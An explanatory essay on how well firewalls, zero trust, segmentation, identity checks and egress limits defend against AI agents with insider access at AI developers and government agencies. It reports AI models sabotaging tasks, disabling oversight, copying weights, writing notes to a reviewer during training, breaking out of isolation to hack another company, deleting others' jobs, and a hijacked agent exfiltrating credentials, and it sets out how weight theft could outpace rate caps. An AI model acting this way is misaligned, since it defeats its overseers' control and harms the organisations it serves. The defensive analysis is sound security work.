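# Whether security built against outside attackers protects against AI with insider access

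## What separates security against outsiders from security against insiders?

Computer security protects systems and data from people and programs that would read, change or destroy them without permission. Most of it was developed to keep outsiders from getting in. A smaller branch deals with people who already have access, such as a salesman who copies the customer list the week before he resigns. Companies that develop AI now have to think about their own models as insiders too. They run these models on their own networks, which is usually called internal deployment, and many of the models work as agents, using tools and working credentials to run commands, edit code and carry out tasks with many steps. How well existing defenses work against such a model depends on what each defense does, and defenses against outsiders do rather different things from defenses against insiders.

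### The terms

An outsider has no access to an organization's systems, or only the narrow access a customer gets, such as checking a balance on a bank's website. An insider is a person or an AI system with authorized access to the organization's systems, data or staff, whether or not they intend harm. A bank's payroll clerk is an insider. The perimeter separates outsiders from insiders. It includes the locked office door and, in software, the firewall, which filters traffic between the internet and the organization's network.

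Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization determines what that user may do. A bank clerk's password authenticates her, and her authorization lets her open the payroll records but not the source code of the bank's app. Least privilege is the rule that each user or program should be authorized to access only what its task requires, so a contractor hired to repair the login page can edit that page but nothing in payroll.

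Other controls confine things that are already running. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. For example, an IT department might open a suspicious attachment on a machine that has no connection to the office network. Egress control limits what data can leave a network, where it can go and how fast. It might let a laptop send ordinary email but stop it from uploading the whole customer database to an unknown server.

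Zero trust was a response to the weaknesses of perimeter security. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) illustrate these with an airport in *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. Passengers go through one security checkpoint into a boarding area where everyone is trusted equally, and the checkpoint can impose no further controls on them. A company network with a good firewall and few internal controls works the same way, so an attacker who gets through can move from machine to machine. Zero trust moves the checkpoint close to each resource worth protecting. One component evaluates every request based on the user, device and circumstances, and another then opens or refuses the connection. A clerk who wants to use the payroll database is checked at her own desk just as she would be in a café. Few organizations have fully adopted zero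 trust, and Rose and colleagues expected most to combine it with perimeter security.

### Automatic limits and human checks

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed in 2025 sorting defenses by whom they guard against. Against outsiders, he argued, a company relies mostly on limits that its software is supposed to enforce whatever the outsider does. A Facebook user can type anything into a new post, but no text should bring up a stranger's private messages. A customer of Amazon's cloud service can run any program on a rented machine but should still be unable to read another customer's files. Nobody at either company reviews these actions one at a time, and there are too many users for anyone to do so.

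The same companies' engineers could not do their jobs under such limits. Some administer the machines that hold user data, and others write code that will run on them, so a malicious engineer could abuse administrator access or insert harmful code. Companies instead rely on other people to check engineers' work. In code review, a colleague reads a change before it reaches systems with sensitive data. Multi-party authorization requires two or more parties to approve a sensitive action. Both take people's time and depend on how carefully the reviewers pay attention.

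It is not obvious whether insiders or outsiders are harder to defend against. Insiders need broader access and finer-grained permissions, which leaves more to defend. But a company has fewer engineers than users, and each engineer gets fewer tries. An outsider can probe a login page for months, while a company that catches an employee probing its controls can fire them or call the police. Shlegeris worries that AI may combine both difficulties, with an insider's access and the numbers of a user base, though whether AI workers need that much access is disputed.

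He described the distinction as a spectrum, and defenses against both groups do mix automatic limits with human labor. Catching hackers who have got past the automatic limits takes security staff who investigate odd events. A well-run firm also automates part of its defense against its own engineers by giving them a menu of actions it knows to be safe, so that they seldom need the power to run any command on live machines. Large firms may also place a static limit on insiders by keeping administrators out of the systems that log what administrators do.

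Security practitioners objected that the distinction between outsiders and insiders is blurry, because the most damaging outsiders are those who steal an insider's credentials. Software treats a thief who logs in with a clerk's password as the clerk. This is the reason for the maxim "assume breach", which means designing a system as though an attacker already had some access to it. Zero trust starts from the same assumption.

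The objection is right about how attackers get in, but it weakens the distinction less than it first appears to. Rose and colleagues, who want firms to treat their own networks as compromised, concede that someone with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. In their example, an attacker or corrupted employee with a human resources worker's credentials and company computer may still be able to open the employee database. A zero trust design should keep that account out of everything else, and it may detect use that differs from the account's normal pattern. But access rules don't block misuse that falls within the account's ordinary business, so a person or another system has to judge whether a particular use is proper. The important division for defense is therefore between actions that the permissions block and actions that they allow, regardless of whether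 an outside attacker, an employee or an AI is using the account.

### Harm done with valid access

Governments were working on insider threats long before AI models had access to computer systems. In October 2011 a U.S. executive order set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to help federal agencies protect classified information from misuse by people with access to it. The U.S. Government's *National Insider Threat Policy*, issued in November 2012, defines an insider as any person with authorized access to a government resource, including staff, buildings, information and networks. It defines the insider threat as the danger that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to damage the country's security. The Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still builds on the 2012 policy and its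 twenty-six minimum standards.

This definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers both an analyst who sells secrets and one who leaves them on a train. *Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the U.S. agency for civilian cyber defense, also includes contractors, vendors, repair staff, and anyone who once had access and has since left. But the official wording covers only humans. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as a person who breaks an organization's trust through conduct that could do harm. They point out that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition cover AI too.

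Robert Hanssen is the standard example of how much damage an insider can do. As a senior FBI official, he had authorized access to highly classified material, including counterintelligence data and intelligence from human sources, and he passed counterintelligence to Moscow. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum largely from the AI testing group Apollo Research, cites his case in noting that some human insiders hid their actions for decades. Another speaker in *Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation with Shlegeris, calls it one of the more notorious insider cases, with massive losses of sensitive information.

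Most of the controls listed earlier would not have stopped Robert Hanssen. His employer had already let him inside the perimeter. Authentication would have confirmed his identity, and authorization would have opened the files his post entitled him to read. Least privilege might have reduced what he could sell, but a counterintelligence official needs access to counterintelligence information to do the job. Someone could have caught him by asking why he wanted a given file and where it went afterward.

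Companies face the same difficulty. The Task Force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) warns that organizations with gates, guards and firewalls remain open to theft by insiders. It gives the example of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts energy firm that kept its wind-turbine software on a separate server in Europe and sharply limited access to it. These controls may well have kept out everyone they were meant to keep out, but the firm's largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, got the source code by enticing an employee in Austria who had access. The firm's workforce fell from more than 900 to about 250 by July 2015.

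### Mistake, hijacking and misalignment

An AI agent with valid access can cause harm by mistake, because an outsider has hijacked it, or because it is misaligned. The damage, such as a deleted database or a leaked file, may look the same in all three cases, but which defenses can work depends on the cause.

Mistakes are the simplest insider threat to explain. CISA gives the example of an employee who mistypes an address and emails a sensitive document to a competitor, and notes that organizations can reduce such accidents but not prevent them all. Similarly, an AI agent told to clear old files from a disk might confuse two folder names and erase the backups. Such accidents can do serious damage, but they don't involve a deliberate attempt to evade safeguards, so the ordinary remedies (a second reader, a spare copy, narrower permissions) work about as well against them as against human error.

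In a hijacking, an outsider acts through an insider's account. Rose and colleagues described this risk in 2020 for software agents that manage network security. An attacker who can interact with an agent might trick it into a task that the attacker isn't permitted to perform, or might steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. They also noted that an agent may face weaker login checks than a human administrator, such as needing only a digital key where the human needs a second proof of identity. Martin and Mercer's human insiders similarly range from those who act on their own to those whom an outside party manipulates, directs or coerces. They judge that insiders directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, have the greatest potential to cause harm. Defenses built against outsiders still have something to detect or block in a hijacking, because the outsider's instructions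 have to get in and, if the aim is theft, the stolen material has to get out.

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues collect examples from research settings in which models sabotaged a task, covertly gained the use of a restricted tool, tried to disable their own oversight, or tried to copy out their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. They caution that behavior in tests designed to provoke it need not recur in deployment, but note that some anomalous behavior has also appeared outside the laboratory. On that basis they call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. This fairly describes the damage a model could do with a given set of permissions, but extending it to how the model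 comes to do that damage, or what would stop it, is a much bigger claim.

Martin and Mercer are warier of human comparisons. They argue that what looks like calculated deceit in a language model may be only statistical reasoning applied to an ambiguous instruction. This distinction hardly matters for the official definition, which also covers unwitting harm, but part of it matters for defense. Suppose this time that the agent clearing the disk identifies the backups correctly, has instructions to leave them alone, and deletes them anyway because that is the quickest way to finish the job. Whether or not it "meant" harm, this is a different problem from a confused folder name. A clearer label would have prevented the accident but would not prevent this deletion. If the agent also needed approval before it could finish, it might try to get around that step too. The two problems can be hard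 to tell apart from a log of commands, and some real cases will fall between them.

When the possible adversary is a model already working inside a company, misalignment is the main concern because defenses against outsiders do the least to stop it. A misaligned agent can cause harm without any outsider breaking in or sending it a message. It logs in as itself, with permissions someone deliberately gave it, and the harm may consist of actions those permissions allow.

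## How much inside access do AI systems have, and do they need it?

A language model by itself can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a program that picks out commands in the text and runs them under an account. The model can then read, change and start whatever that account can. Its access depends more on the account than on the machine it runs on. A systems administrator who replied to Shlegeris's *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025) pointed out that a model has no special privileges on the computer it runs on unless it exploits a flaw. The computers that hold its weights can also be separate from the ones it works on.

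The same model can have almost no access in one job and a great deal in another. At an AI developer, a model may run in a training or test sandbox, act as a coding or research agent with an employee's permissions, or act as an agent that reviews code or runs infrastructure.

### What a model can reach in each position

A model in a sandbox typically gets a task and the files for it. For example, it might get a folder of buggy code and score points if its repair passes the tests. It can read and change anything in that folder and run programs there, and the sandbox should block everything else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its training and test workloads have typically run in sandboxes isolated from its production systems, the live systems that serve customers. Its default for cybersecurity tests is now a sandbox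 with no internet access. That sandbox can connect only to the interface through which the model receives and returns text, and the keys to that interface are kept outside the sandbox. Some tests need internet access, which lets the model contact far more systems than its task involves.

A model in training can also affect its own weights, which are outside its sandbox, without leaving the sandbox or having permission to edit them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely, including behavior that got its score by cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of this. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one.

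A coding or research agent often works through the account of the employee who started it. At a typical software company, this lets the agent read the same code, internal documents and logs as the employee, edit the same files, and start tests or experiments on shared computers. The agent's access therefore depends on the employee's role. A designer's agent may have no access to the model weights, while an agent working for someone who trains models might be able to reach them.

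Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an agent with a lot of access. After a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster, the large group of linked computers running the jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. The company does place extra limits on its most autonomous internal agents, which work either in sandboxes or under an automated check on their actions.

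Reviewing code requires much less access. A reviewing agent has to read a proposed change and enough of the surrounding code to understand it, and it may only need permission to post comments or block the change. But it can have a lot of influence, because other people and agents may rely on its verdict. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged into the company's main codebase. When the company ran this kind of review on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat site.

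An agent that runs infrastructure needs a different kind of access. It may have little reason to read files, but it has to start and stop jobs, change how machines are set up and perhaps decide which programs can connect to each other. Pistillo and colleagues give a human example of what such access makes possible. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fiber-optic network, and he denied others administrative control over parts of it.

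### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic reported that it could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person wrote. Its executives had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

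Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a newer figure. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't show how much of this code went into production without human edits. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counted.

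In August 2026, Anthropic's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once, not counting agents on its other platforms, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so there were between five and six of these agents for each employee, technical or not. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents' combined working hours passed those of the company's human staff in March. By August, the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. The Russian technology site iXBT cautioned, in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), that these hours count computing and tool use and don't measure how much useful work the agents did.

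Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Mint, this figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI collaborates, which means it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads, which means it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to a company statement quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Anthropic rated its work using internal records, such as messages on Slack, the office chat service, and put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

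In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the research priorities. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, noted that OpenAI had also disclosed that it had paused some of its training after its models hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The "intern" is a level of ability and Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, so comparing them doesn't show which company relies more on its agents.

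All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic has warned that it calculates several of its operating metrics from internal data and that no third party has verified them, Infobae reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the other main evidence, tests of what models can do, may not reflect how much work companies have automated. It proposes tracking measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, and whether human oversight keeps pace.

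A bigger problem for security is that none of these figures measures access. Claude could write nearly all of a company's code with little access, if people or other software decided where each change went, and an agent that writes no code might be able to shut down the cluster. Neither the share of merged code nor the number of agents shows how many agents can open customer data, how many can reach the weights, or how long their credentials last. The 26% figure is a little more informative. An agent that completes most of a task from a high-level prompt is probably choosing which files to open and which programs to run, so the share of work done this way suggests how often agents make those choices without step-by-step direction.

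### Access inside the U.S. government

Like AI developers, U.S. national security agencies give models inside access, according to public evidence collected by Pistillo and colleagues. The Department of War has deployed AI models on classified networks, including those at Impact Levels 6 and 7 on its scale of network sensitivity. GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users. Staff can build their own agents on it, and the department has authorized these agents to work at Impact Level 5, with its most sensitive unclassified data.

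According to press reports, the National Security Agency uses AI models to scan systems for exploitable weaknesses, and the military uses AI to identify and prioritize targets in live operations. The memo notes that an insider's access can include a special understanding of an organization as well as permission to open its files. A model that has scanned an agency's defenses could still have information about their weak points after it loses its connection to them, if its memory or stored notes survive.

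These examples show that models work in very sensitive places, but they show less about what each model can do there. A model that summarizes documents a user selects has much less access than an agent that searches a network on its own, even if both run at the same Impact Level. The number of users is also a poor guide to the number of agents, since many people may only be asking a chatbot questions.

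### The case for and against wide access

Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often planned to treat their AI engineers as outsiders, letting them use only a small, locked-down set of tools. He guessed that this wouldn't work, though he wasn't sure. To do an engineer's job, he argued, an AI will need an engineer's wide access, and automatic limits can't protect everything that such access exposes. He was more definite that AI workers would outnumber the people overseeing them, and Anthropic's figures bear this out. If he is also right about access, companies will face the combination that worries him, in which AI workers have wide access and outnumber their overseers.

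One person who replied to him gave a reason to expect AI systems to have wide access. If a company wants AI to carry a project from start to finish, each permission it withholds would slow the project down, because an employee with that permission would have to do the step instead. The delay would be small only if the AI were too weak to do the rest of the project well, and such an AI would be less of a worry anyway.

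Several other replies disagreed. One person thought a company could probably get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. The AI could report when it expected wider access to help, and a person could decide whether to grant it. The numbers are a guess, and nobody offered a measurement for either side. But this is the usual argument for least privilege, since an agent rarely needs everything that the engineer who started it can open.

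Companies could also split the work among different agents. A writing agent might read part of the codebase, test its changes in an isolated environment and propose them to other agents. Reviewing agents could approve a change, send it back or flag it as suspicious, but not write one. Other agents could guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. Companies already limit their staff's access in similar ways. Most employees can't open the accounts receivable, and technology firms tightly restrict access to their live databases, mainly because they fear that a junior developer will cause a disaster with one wrong command.

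Permissions could be even narrower for an AI than for a person. One reply argued that a person would quit if they had to repeat a single step a thousand times and ask permission each time. This wouldn't be a problem for an AI, which can also read the background to a new task very quickly. A company could therefore give each agent access to particular database rows for one task and withdraw it afterward, which would be too slow with human staff.

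Another objection was that coding agents don't change who is responsible, because an employee still hands the task to an agent, reads the result and submits it for a colleague to review. This was a fair description of many companies in 2025, and it still fits some of the work. It fits less well where an agent completes most of a task from a high-level prompt. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An employee can still be responsible for all that code but may not have read it carefully.

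### Fixing one bug with broad or narrow permissions

Suppose customers of a software company complain that the sales reports they download have the wrong totals. An engineer asks an agent to fix the bug. The company could let the agent use all of her permissions, or it could create a set of permissions just for this task.

| | Broad access | Per-task access |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The engineer's own, which keeps working after the fix | A temporary one, which expires when the task closes |
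| Can read | All the code, documents, logs and customer records that the engineer can | The report feature's code and tests, and made-up sales records |
| Can change | Any code or live setting that the engineer can | A separate copy of the report feature's code |
| Can start | Any program or job that the engineer can | The report feature's tests, on an isolated machine |
| A human must | Assign the task and approve the finished change | Assign the task, set its limits, approve any extra access and approve the finished change |

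With broad access, the agent looks up a customer who complained, compares the sales records with the report and finds that sales made near midnight are counted on the wrong day. It traces the error to shared code that handles dates, corrects it and tests the correction against live records. It next contacts the engineer when the change is ready for review. While it works, though, it could also read every other customer's sales, or change a program or start a job that has nothing to do with reports. If the company's systems let the engineer put a change into production alone, the agent could do that too, and the final human approval would be a custom that the systems don't enforce.

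With per-task access, the agent starts with the made-up records. None of them contains a sale near midnight, so the tests all pass and the agent asks for real examples. The engineer, or whoever is in charge of the data, releases five of the complaining customer's records with the names removed. The agent finds the error but has to stop again, because the date code belongs to another team and forty other programs use it. A person has to decide whether to let the agent edit that code or to pass the problem to the other team. Someone then reviews the finished change, as before.

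The narrow version protects the customer records, the unrelated programs and the live settings. It requires two extra decisions, both at points where an engineer might want to be consulted anyway. But somebody chose the narrow permissions based on a mistaken belief about which code was at fault. If the people reviewing requests for extra access approve every one to keep the work moving, the agent may get nearly as much access as it would have had under the engineer's account. Even with its original permissions, it could put something harmful in the report code.

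A company could save the engineer's time by having another agent approve the extra access. An automatic rule might be enough for a simple request, such as one for five records with the names removed. A request to edit code that forty programs depend on is much harder to judge by rule. A second agent could judge it, but the company would then have to trust that agent with the decision.

### Whether companies will accept the cost

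Even people who prefer narrow permissions may doubt that companies will use them. One reply to Shlegeris argued that agents that handle a whole job will probably work better than a chain of specialized agents, and will be cheaper and easier to build. Human attention is already scarce. Business Today reported that agents in Anthropic's study spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and Anthropic has said that human code review has become a bottleneck. Each extra approval required by narrow permissions would add to the wait, unless software could grant it.

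A company that waits to give AI systems inside access may fall behind its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company as saying that its core plan is to use AI to help build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic has reason to emphasize to investors how much it gains from its own product, but the value of its internal use of Claude, measured at customer prices, did grow more than 250-fold between January and September. According to Business Standard, that value passed Anthropic's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026.

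Companies do sometimes limit access even when it slows them down, however. Most software companies don't give every developer full control of the live servers, though their teams could ship features faster that way. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It paused work on most new product features during this effort. One reason for the effort was that Anthropic was using agents internally on a scale that its traditional access controls weren't built for. This shows that an AI developer will give up some speed to limit access, at least once its security staff consider the danger serious, but not that it can run most of its agents with narrow permissions.

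A more basic problem with dividing work among AI agents the way companies divide it among people is that the agents may be copies of one model. As one reply to Shlegeris put it, an accountant and an electrician would find it hard to agree on a scheme to rob their employer, but much easier if they shared a brain. If one copy writes a change and another reviews it, both may miss the same flaws, and if the model is misaligned, the reviewer may have the same reason as the writer to let a harmful change through. Splitting the roles would still limit what each agent can do on its own, which is useful against mistakes and hijacking, but a company shouldn't count the two copies as independent judges. Using a different model for review might help, although models built in similar ways could still share some weaknesses.

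Companies may also give AI agents narrower roles because many agents share the same model. If one of a hundred human developers keeps submitting dangerous code, the company can dismiss that person and lose about 1% of its team. If one of a hundred identical agents does something dangerous, the others might do the same, so a fix has to cover all of them. Another reply argued that this gives companies a commercial reason to specialize their agents, since restricting one role is cheaper than restricting every agent.

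How far companies can take per-task permissions also depends on memory. They suit agents that do one job and then disappear, but some participants in the discussion suspected that much valuable work needs an AI that remembers a project for months, as an experienced employee does. Such an agent could still get a new credential for each task, but it would carry what it had learned into the next one, including anything it had read in a database it could no longer access.

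The crashed training jobs test the dispute better than the sales reports do. Nobody knew at the start which of many settings was to blame, so nobody could have written an exact list of permissions in advance. This partly supports Shlegeris. Claude needed to examine a wide range of jobs and start its own tests, but it's less clear that it needed the power to change or stop other people's jobs, and the company could have required a person to apply the final fix. For many such tasks, wide permission to read and narrow permission to change things might be enough, though the agent could still leak anything it was able to read.

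Shlegeris's critics are probably right about ordinary jobs like the sales reports, and those may be most of what agents do. But if a company can get 80% of the benefit from 20% of the access, the remaining benefit comes from agents with much more access. They probably include agents that repair failures across a whole cluster or manage the training of new models, and these agents work close to the systems a company most needs to protect.

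## Which defenses against outside attackers still work when the AI is already inside?

The defenses around model weights are a good test of existing security against an AI insider, because some of the agents with the widest access work close to the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten of these defenses. Four deal with stolen credentials: hardware keys for logging in, a rule that only company-managed devices can connect, hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects requests from outside approved network locations. Another four limit how fast data can leave, where anyone can store weights, which programs can run on employees' devices, and how far an intruder can move between networks. One of the remaining two requires a second employee to approve access, and the other collects logs so that software can search them for anomalies.

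Anthropic's ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, along with unsophisticated insiders. The company says it can't yet defend against "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access, not skill, an agent that trains models may fit it however simple its methods are. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next edition, Anthropic listed ten matching controls in August, redacted its caveats on six of them and still left sophisticated insiders out. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer can defend against them either.

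### Firewalls and login checks

Firewalls are designed to stop attackers outside the network, and login checks are designed to stop attackers who have no valid credential or have stolen one. An agent that an employee starts on a company laptop fits neither description. It runs on an approved device, sends requests from an approved location, and uses the credential for the account it is supposed to use. A rule that only approved software can run doesn't stop the agent either, because the agent is approved. Requiring a new login every hour might interrupt an agent working overnight, and a hardware key that a person has to touch keeps the agent from logging in to a new system alone. But the agent can still use any session the employee has already opened.

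These checks keep out people who would break in and hijack an agent. They also limit what a model could do with copied credentials. If an agent sent its login details to a machine elsewhere, Anthropic's location rule should make them useless there.

Firewalls also depend on the company knowing its own network. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security vendor Forescout points out that a rule may block one route to a system while a forgotten connection leaves another open. Human attackers look for such routes too, but an agent that keeps trying alternatives until it finishes its task may find them sooner. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had bypassed controls isolating them from the internet and had broken into systems at Hugging Face. The Forescout manager recommends networks that block every connection not specifically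 allowed, so that a forgotten one stays closed.

### Encryption of stored weights

Encryption protects a file from someone who has the file but not the key. It works against a thief who takes a disk or copies a backup, and equally well against an agent that can open the storage system but can't use the key.

A model can't ordinarily run on weights that stay encrypted. A server decrypts them into its memory, and a program with enough control over that server can read them there. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) begins with an attacker who has already compromised the server and reached unencrypted weights. An agent whose job includes loading weights can reach them without compromising anything, because the system decrypts the file for it.

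Against an AI insider, encryption is only as good as the decision about who can use the key. A company can, for example, have a second employee approve each request to use the key, but it then relies on the approval as much as on the encryption.

### Network segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into zones, such as office computers, customer services and training clusters, with few connections between them. It is designed for an attacker who already controls something in a less sensitive zone and wants to move to a more sensitive one. A misaligned agent fits this description fairly well, except that it didn't have to break in. If an agent in the office zone has no route to the training cluster, it can't do anything there, whether it is confused, hijacked or misaligned.

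An AI confined to one zone can still do damage there. rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own. Isolating the cluster couldn't have helped, since all of this happened inside it, but restricting each agent to deleting jobs it had started might have.

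Services that several zones share can also break the separation between them. The agents in the OpenAI incident exploited shared infrastructure, according to TechRadar. And some agents need access to several zones to do their jobs, such as one that collects logs from every system to find the cause of a failure.

People outside a company usually can't tell how well it has divided its network. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. House, wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company hadn't fully answered some questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

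### Identity checks between services

Programs inside a company send each other requests. In an older design, a customer database might answer any request that came from the internal network. With identity checks between services, each program must prove its identity, and the database answers only the programs on its list. This defense assumes that the attacker may be inside the network but can't impersonate a trusted program.

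If a database accepts requests only from the billing program, it will refuse an agent that is fixing a sales report and tries to get customer records directly. But if the company runs the agent under the billing program's credential, the database can't tell the two apart.

It therefore matters whose identity an agent uses. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, each session gets its own token with reduced permissions, and the company can cancel it without affecting the user's login. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* leaves open whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users', and suggests that the answer may be a mixture. A separate identity makes it easier to give an agent less access than its user has, and to tell afterward which of them took an action.

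### Why dividing the inside works better than guarding the boundary

Firewalls and logins are much less effective against an AI insider because they control who gets in, and the company has already let the agent in. Segmentation and identity checks apply again each time the agent tries to move from one part of the company to another, and they work without anyone having to judge why it is trying. Anthropic makes a similar point about sandboxes, saying that a credential that never enters one can't leak from it, whether through the actions of a user, a model or an attacker.

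These defenses are weakened by the openings a company has to leave so the AI can work. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article for the security firm NCC Group, advises treating language models as potential attackers and denying them anything an attacker shouldn't have. This is good advice for a chatbot that reads strangers' messages, which is close to the systems the article discusses. A company can't follow it for an agent that repairs its training cluster, because the agent needs access that no attacker should have, so the company can only keep that access narrow.

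Zero trust helps against stolen identities because a thief with an employee's password usually lacks the employee's laptop, location or hardware key. It does little to stop misuse of a valid identity. An agent misusing its own account has the same device, location and credential as when it was doing its job, so checking them again turns up nothing wrong.

Identity checks can fail to stop an AI agent that is working for a legitimate user, as an exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher testing the company's defenses tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, its coding agent, instructions that looked routine but included a step that sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 tries. The request came from a real employee using a real account. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped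 the theft, either by blocking the outgoing transfer or by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. The agent in this exercise was hijacked, but a misaligned agent that chose to send the credentials would have passed the same identity checks.

### Egress control

Egress control applies to outgoing data, whether a stranger, an employee or an AI agent is sending it. It assumes that the attacker has already reached the data and has to move a lot of it past a point the company controls. That assumption holds at least as well for an AI stealing weights as for a person, who might instead carry a drive out of the building.

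Capping how fast data can leave can stretch the theft of a model's weights from hours to days. Suppose the weights fill a 1-terabyte file, which is a million megabytes. Copying it out takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes per second and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte, and a 3-terabyte file would take almost 35 days at the slower speed.

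The delay is useful because it gives someone time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability *p* of catching the theft on any given day. The probability that the thief finishes is (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *T* is the number of days the theft takes. If *p* is 10%, an illustrative figure, a theft that takes 11.6 days succeeds about 30% of the time, and one that takes 2.8 hours about 99% of the time. If nobody is watching, *p* is zero and the cap only makes the thief wait. The theft could also take less than 11.6 days, because Brown and colleagues found in tests on small models that an attacker could shrink weights about sixteenfold before sending them, with little loss of quality.

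Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, recommend limiting the rate of outgoing data because this makes large-scale theft difficult or detectable. Such limits do much less to prevent small thefts. A 20-character password is about 20 bytes, so under a cap of 1 megabyte per second it leaves in a fifty-thousandth of a second. A cap low enough to delay it by a day would make the network useless for anything else. Companies can't block all outgoing data, because a server that answers customers has to send them text. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that checking this text can slow a hidden leak enough to hinder the theft of weights, but not of small secrets.

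A cap on outgoing data also doesn't prevent harm that stays inside the company. An AI could alter the code that pays suppliers, or run an unauthorized copy of itself on the company's own machines, without sending anything out. Anthropic assesses the second danger, among others, in its report.

Many egress controls check where data is going as well as how fast. Claude Cowork had a list of approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a hijacked Claude could send a user's files to somebody else's account on that service, because the filter checked the address but not the account. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats each approved address as permission to use everything available there, which is a good reason to keep such lists short.

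### Hardware-backed isolation

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. The program that runs it, called a hypervisor, uses features of the processor to keep it separate from the real machine and from other virtual machines. Cloud companies rent virtual machines to strangers, so this separation has to hold even if a customer is hostile and has full control of their virtual machine. Few other common defenses are built on assumptions that already fit an AI agent.

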